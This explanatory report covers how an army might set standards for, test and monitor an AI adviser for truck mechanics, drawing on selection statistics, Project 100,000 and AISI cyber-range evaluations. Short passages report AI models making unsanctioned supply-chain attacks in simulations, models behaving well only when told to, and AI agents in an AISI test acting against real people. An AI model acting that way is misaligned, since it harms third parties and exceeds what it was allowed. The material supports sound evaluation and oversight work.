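After its trials, an army has to choose an adviser and decide whether it is good enough to use. A validity coefficient helps with the choice because it indicates how often the higher-scoring of two advisers will be the better one. It can't show that an adviser is good enough, because the correlation would stay the same if every adviser performed worse by the same amount. Deciding that requires an absolute standard, such as finding 75 percent of faults within an hour, and direct evidence that the adviser meets it.

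The army should also set a rule for doubtful results before the trial. With 450 jobs in the adviser's half of the planned trial, the margin of error is about six percentage points. If the army approves any adviser that finds at least 75 percent of faults in the trial, one whose true rate is 74 percent will often pass. If it requires the result to exceed 75 percent by the full margin of error, the adviser has to find about 81 percent, and one with a true rate of 80 percent will fail more often than not. The choice between these rules depends on whether approving an inadequate adviser would do more harm than rejecting an adequate one.

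### Cut-off scores and the cost of mistakes

Military recruiters face the same problem with people. According to the National Research Council, the services try to avoid both accepting too many recruits who fail and rejecting too many who would have succeeded. The Council's invented table of 400 people, with a correlation of .40, can show how the relative seriousness of these two errors determines the cut-off.

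Suppose an employer accepts the middle and high scorers. It hires 18 people who perform unacceptably and rejects 53 low scorers who would have been at least adequate. Accepting only high scorers would avoid 16 of the 18 failures but lose another 184 adequate people, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 11.5 times as bad as losing an adequate recruit. Accepting everyone would add 53 adequate people and 47 failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure is less than about 1.1 times as bad. The correlation is .40 in every case, so choosing a cut-off also requires a judgment of how bad each kind of error is.

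Each military service has a minimum score for enlistment and separate minimums for particular jobs, some much higher. The heads of the training schools argue for the standards of their own jobs, and the jobs compete for recruits, so a cut-off probably reflects supply and bargaining as well as evidence. An army could also set different standards for different uses of an AI adviser, such as a higher one for advice about brakes than for advice about headlights.

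### How much selection improves the odds

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who would perform adequately. In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing how far a test improves on it, given the test's validity and the share of candidates accepted. The calculation assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed. With a validity of .40 and only the top fifth accepted, the results are:

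| Adequate among all candidates | Adequate among the top fifth | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The test helps most when about half the candidates are adequate. If nearly all of them are, there are few failures to avoid. If only a tenth are, the test doubles the employer's chances of choosing an adequate candidate, but 78 percent of those who pass will still be inadequate. An army faces the same problem when it chooses AI systems for a job that few of them can do.

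The gain is smaller when there are only a few systems to choose from. The best of five advisers usually isn't as far above average as the top fifth of a large group, because a group of five may include no outstanding one. If half of all advisers are adequate, the top scorer of five has about a 69 percent chance of being adequate, compared with 73 percent for the top fifth of a large group. The top scorer of two has a 59 percent chance.

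The gain is smaller still if the five advisers have similar scores. If their scores are spread half as widely as those of advisers in general, the formula for range restriction lowers the validity from .40 to .21. The top scorer then has about a 60 percent chance of being adequate, assuming that half of such advisers are adequate. If all five use the same underlying model, they may all be adequate or all be inadequate, and then it makes no difference which one the army picks.

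### Project 100,000

The US military deliberately lowered its entry cut-off and recorded the results. Between October 1966 and December 1971, it admitted 341,127 men who would previously have failed its mental or physical standards. In *Reassessing Project 100,000*, Warne (2026) reviews the research on the programme, which was named for its goal of adding 100,000 such men a year.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented the lower standards as a way out of poverty. He believed that aptitude tests underestimated poor young men, and that with good teaching the military could give them skills for civilian life. Critics have often called the policy a way to fight in Vietnam without drafting the middle class. Warne replies that the idea predates the heavy demand for troops, and that Congress had already refused to pay for a similar training scheme. McNamara could lower the standards without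 asking Congress for money. Whatever his motives, the war soon made the extra men useful.

Many officers opposed the project, and in 1967 the Department of Defense gave each service a quota. The Marine Corps objected vigorously but took roughly 38,000 of the men, according to Dawson's *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (1994).

About 91 percent of the recruits got in under the lower mental standards, and most of those had AFQT scores between the 10th and 15th percentiles. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Project 100,000* gives the traditional minimum as 31, but according to Warne, the Marine Corps already took high school graduates with scores as low as the 10th percentile.

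| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Then passed job training | 90% | 96% |
| Faced a court martial within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached pay grade E-4 or above within about two years | 67% | 82% |

These figures imply that about 85 percent of the men passed both stages of training, compared with 94 percent of the others. The old cut-off would have excluded 85 men who could pass for every 15 failures it prevented.

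The pass rates somewhat overstate the programme's success. The failure rate in basic training rose to 12.4 percent in the year to June 1970, against 4.4 percent for the comparison group. HistoryNet's review of a book by Hamilton Gregory reports that headquarters pressed training units to pass the men, and that instructors often bent the standards to do so. If this was common, the pass rate partly reflects that pressure. It also doesn't measure how much effort the training took. According to a Belfer Center article, teaching these men some tasks could take four times as long as teaching higher scorers, and could require six times the prompting.

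Most of the men also went into low-skill jobs. When the Navy put 30 of the better scorers through a course in airframe repair, six (20 percent) failed despite extra help and time, compared with a usual failure rate of 1.2 percent. The men were much further behind on job knowledge than on practical tasks such as metalworking, where the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The best evidence on job performance comes from an Army study of tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. Straight after training, men with higher AFQT scores did better on hands-on tests in all four jobs. Low-scoring crewmen and cooks caught up only after five years or more, and most Project 100,000 men served about two. Low-scoring repairmen and supply specialists never caught up. Even so, supervisors rated most men as satisfactory, whatever their scores.

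The AFQT therefore predicted performance, but most of the men below the cut-off could still do the work they were given. Both can be true because the base rate of success in those jobs was high. Warne also concludes that the project disproved McNamara's belief that good teaching would reveal hidden talent. The evidence for this is weaker, since men were not randomly assigned to the programme and the remedial reading courses lasted only weeks or months.

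### Casualties, later life and who pays for an error

Gregory claims that 5,478 of the men died in service, or 1.6 percent. Warne traces the figure to an unnamed "former insider" and could not verify it. An unpublished report found that 0.4 percent of those who joined in 1969 had died by the end of 1970. Applying that rate to everyone in the project gives about 1,365 deaths, which is probably too low because the follow-up was so short.

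The most direct comparison is between Marines. Of the Project 100,000 men who joined for two years around the end of 1967, 4.82 percent died, compared with 4.17 percent of a sample of other Marines who joined in March 1968. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the low scorers were in about as much danger as other Marines. But many of them would have stayed civilians under the old standards, and a death rate of almost 5 percent was far higher than the risk at home.

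The evidence on later life also conflicts. At age 24, veterans with low scores earned 7.5 percent more than similar non-veterans if they had finished high school, and 12.8 percent more if they hadn't. But in a follow-up in 1986 and 1987, 16 percent of the project's veterans were unemployed, compared with 3 percent of non-veterans, and those in full-time work earned 28 percent less an hour. The men who served may already have differed from the others, so neither study shows the effect of military service. About half of the veterans thought service had helped them, and 14 percent thought it had harmed them.

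The Pentagon chose the new cut-off, but the instructors, the men's comrades and above all the men themselves suffered most of the harm when it was wrong. With an AI adviser, the people who choose the standard will probably also be different from those harmed by its mistakes. The supplier gains from a sale and the purchasing office from a quick decision, but the driver gets hurt if the advice on brakes is wrong. Mechanics and drivers should therefore help to set the standard. A strict standard is also easier to defend for software than for recruits, because rejecting an adequate adviser may keep trucks off the road for longer but doesn't deny anyone a job.

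### Showing that dangerous failures are rare

If an adviser gives no dangerous advice in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the solution to

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = .05

which is roughly 3/*n*. No failures in 300 trials leave a rate of up to 1 percent possible, and no failures in 3,000 leave 0.1 percent. If the army's workshops repair 5,000 sets of brakes a year (an invented figure), those limits allow up to 50 dangerous mistakes a year and up to five.

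An adviser has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. With a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit of 0.1 percent, it would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. With a rate of 0.01 percent, the chance would be 74 percent. If one failure occurs, the army needs about 4,700 trials in all to support the same limit.

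The limit also applies only to the model and conditions tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attempts to tamper with software that other programs rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. A failure rate measured on one of those models would therefore have underestimated the risk from GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, if a model behaved well only when told not to do something, a test that always included that instruction would underestimate the failure rate for users who left it out.

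### Why copies and repeats count for less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that the army reaches 300 trials by giving the same 30 faults to copies of the adviser in ten workshops. If every copy gives the same answer to the same fault, the army has in effect run only 30 trials, and a failure rate of almost 10 percent is still possible. If the copies' answers to the same fault correlate at .5, the formula for clustered jobs makes the 300 trials equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.5 percent.

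Repeated conditions have a similar effect. Three thousand jobs in one dry summer would include no frozen brake lines, so they would not test how the adviser handles one.

Copies of a model also make poor safeguards for each other. If two independent advisers each miss one in 20 dangerous faults, both will miss only one in 400. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss every fault the first misses, so the pair would still miss one in 20. The rate for two different models would fall in between, since models from different companies also share many mistakes.

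Because copies of the adviser share their faults, the army should install updates in stages. Suppose an update gives mechanics the wrong procedure for one type of brake, and each of 100 workshops repairs that type once a week. Installing the update everywhere at once could lead to 100 bad repairs in the first week, compared with five if the army started with five workshops. Staging limits the damage while someone finds the error, though it doesn't make the adviser more accurate.

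### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

For some AI models, developers and regulators also want evidence that the model *can't* do something, such as break into a well-defended computer network. In these tests, a high score is a cause for concern, and weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks as an indicator for classifying models by systemic risk. They warn that if the benchmarks don't capture the risk, the classification may create a false sense of security.

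A low score may mean the model lacks the ability. It may also mean testers allowed too few attempts or too little computing, gave the model poor tools, or failed to draw out its best performance. AISI's tests on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for practising attacks, show how much the number of attempts matters. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have about a 34 percent chance of seeing no success. For three older models, AISI had only five runs each at the full computing budget. Five failures in five runs would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 45 percent.

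Failing one hard test is also weak evidence that a model will fail others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in a test of its ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The same model later beat AISI's hardest range.

### AISI's December 2026 cyber-range report

That range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine with network access but had no login details, and they had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research systems' administrator.

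Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the range is at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. AISI's head said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

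The report also states many limits. Those listed by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, include several that made the attack easier than a real one might be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to the attack.
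- A Windows feature that protects login details was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in setting up the router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly.

The network was also small and entirely on-premises, while most organisations use cloud services. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can break into this network, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a real company with staff watching for attacks.

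Other limits may instead cause the test to understate what the models can do. AISI notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so stopping each run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't succeed with more help.

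How to act on such evidence depends on whether decision-makers require proof of safety or proof of danger. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards as a result. Such caution is sensible when wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability could do great harm. Likewise, the mechanics' army should require evidence that the model's advice on brakes is safe, rather than settle for a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

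### The evidence file for the mechanics' adviser

The army should be able to fit the case for its decision on one page. Every result in this example is invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Version 3 of the adviser, with ordinary workshop tools |
| Use | Faults of unknown cause in light trucks, by mechanics in their first three years |
| Standard, set before the trial | 75% of faults found within an hour; for unsupervised use, the whole plausible range must be above 75% |
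| Benchmark | 78% on 200 unpublished questions, run by the army |
| Benchmark's validity | Correlation of .40 across ten advisers in silent running (range −.31 to .82) |
| Silent running | True cause named in 72% of 600 jobs |
| Randomised trial | 77% found with the adviser (range 71 to 83%), 61% without |
| Dangerous advice | None in 300 different staged brake and steering faults (true rate could be up to 1%) |
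| Not tested | Winter, wartime conditions, heavy trucks |

The adviser clearly helps, but it hasn't met the standard for unsupervised use on all faults, because the range for the randomised trial includes rates below 75 percent. The army planned from the start to report three groups of faults separately.

| Faults | With the adviser | Plausible range | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical | 88% | 83 to 93% | 74% |
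| Engine and fuel | 70% | 61 to 79% | 50% |
| Brakes and steering | 60% | 49 to 71% | 45% |

On this evidence, the army could approve the adviser for electrical faults. The adviser falls short of the standard for engine and fuel faults, but the army should still use it for them if a senior mechanic can approve each repair. The improvement there is the largest of the three fault types, and a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes time and parts. The army should keep the adviser off brake and steering jobs until it has run far more staged trials, because 300 staged faults can't rule out a dangerous error in one job out of 100. The benchmark score helped put the adviser on the shortlist, but none of these three decisions depends on it.

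### Who checks the file

Someone who works for neither the supplier nor the purchasing office should check the file and have the authority to block the purchase, as an independent operational tester might. The pressure to pass men in Project 100,000 shows why people with a quota to fill shouldn't also grade the results. The checker should see the dated analysis plan, recalculate the main figures from the raw records, and regrade a random sample of perhaps 50 jobs. A representative of the drivers should read the entries on dangerous advice and untested conditions, since drivers would bear the consequences.

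The approval should state its conditions in terms a foreman can apply. It covers the use of version 3 on light trucks for electrical faults, and for engine and fuel faults if a senior mechanic signs off. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that someone has to review the evidence before use continues.

### Monitoring and retesting

Acceptance rates and complaints are poor ways to detect a decline, because mechanics may keep trusting an adviser that has got worse. The army could instead pick 50 electrical jobs at random each month and have an inspector confirm whether the mechanic found the true cause within the hour. If the true success rate is 88 percent, about six jobs would fail the check each month, and investigating whenever 12 or more fail would cause a false alarm about once in six years. A fall to 70 percent would trigger an investigation in the first month 86 percent of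 the time. A fall to 80 percent would do so only 29 percent of the time, and would typically take three or four months to detect. Checking more jobs would catch a small decline sooner, at a higher cost.

This sampling is far too small to detect rare dangerous advice, so mechanics need an easy way to report near misses. One confirmed case should be enough to suspend the adviser for that type of fault in every workshop, because every copy is likely to make the same mistake.

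Some changes should trigger retesting without waiting for a bad result:

- a new version of the model, or a change to its instructions or tools
- a new type of truck, or use by mechanics with different experience
- a move to a different climate, or to workshops without a reliable network
- evidence that benchmark questions or trial cases have leaked

A model can change while the product's name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but both versions had the same name. The contract should require the supplier to report every change and let the army stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Small changes might need only a repeat of silent running,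 but a change in how mechanics use the advice needs a new trial with mechanics.

The army should also decide in advance what would allow use to resume after a suspension. AISI set similar conditions after AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after making those changes.

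Suspending the adviser would also lead mechanics to miss more faults. In the invented trial, the share of electrical faults found was 14 percentage points lower among mechanics without the adviser, and mechanics who have relied on it for a year may do even worse when they lose it. The army should have mechanics diagnose some faults without the adviser every month, so that it can switch the adviser off when it needs to.
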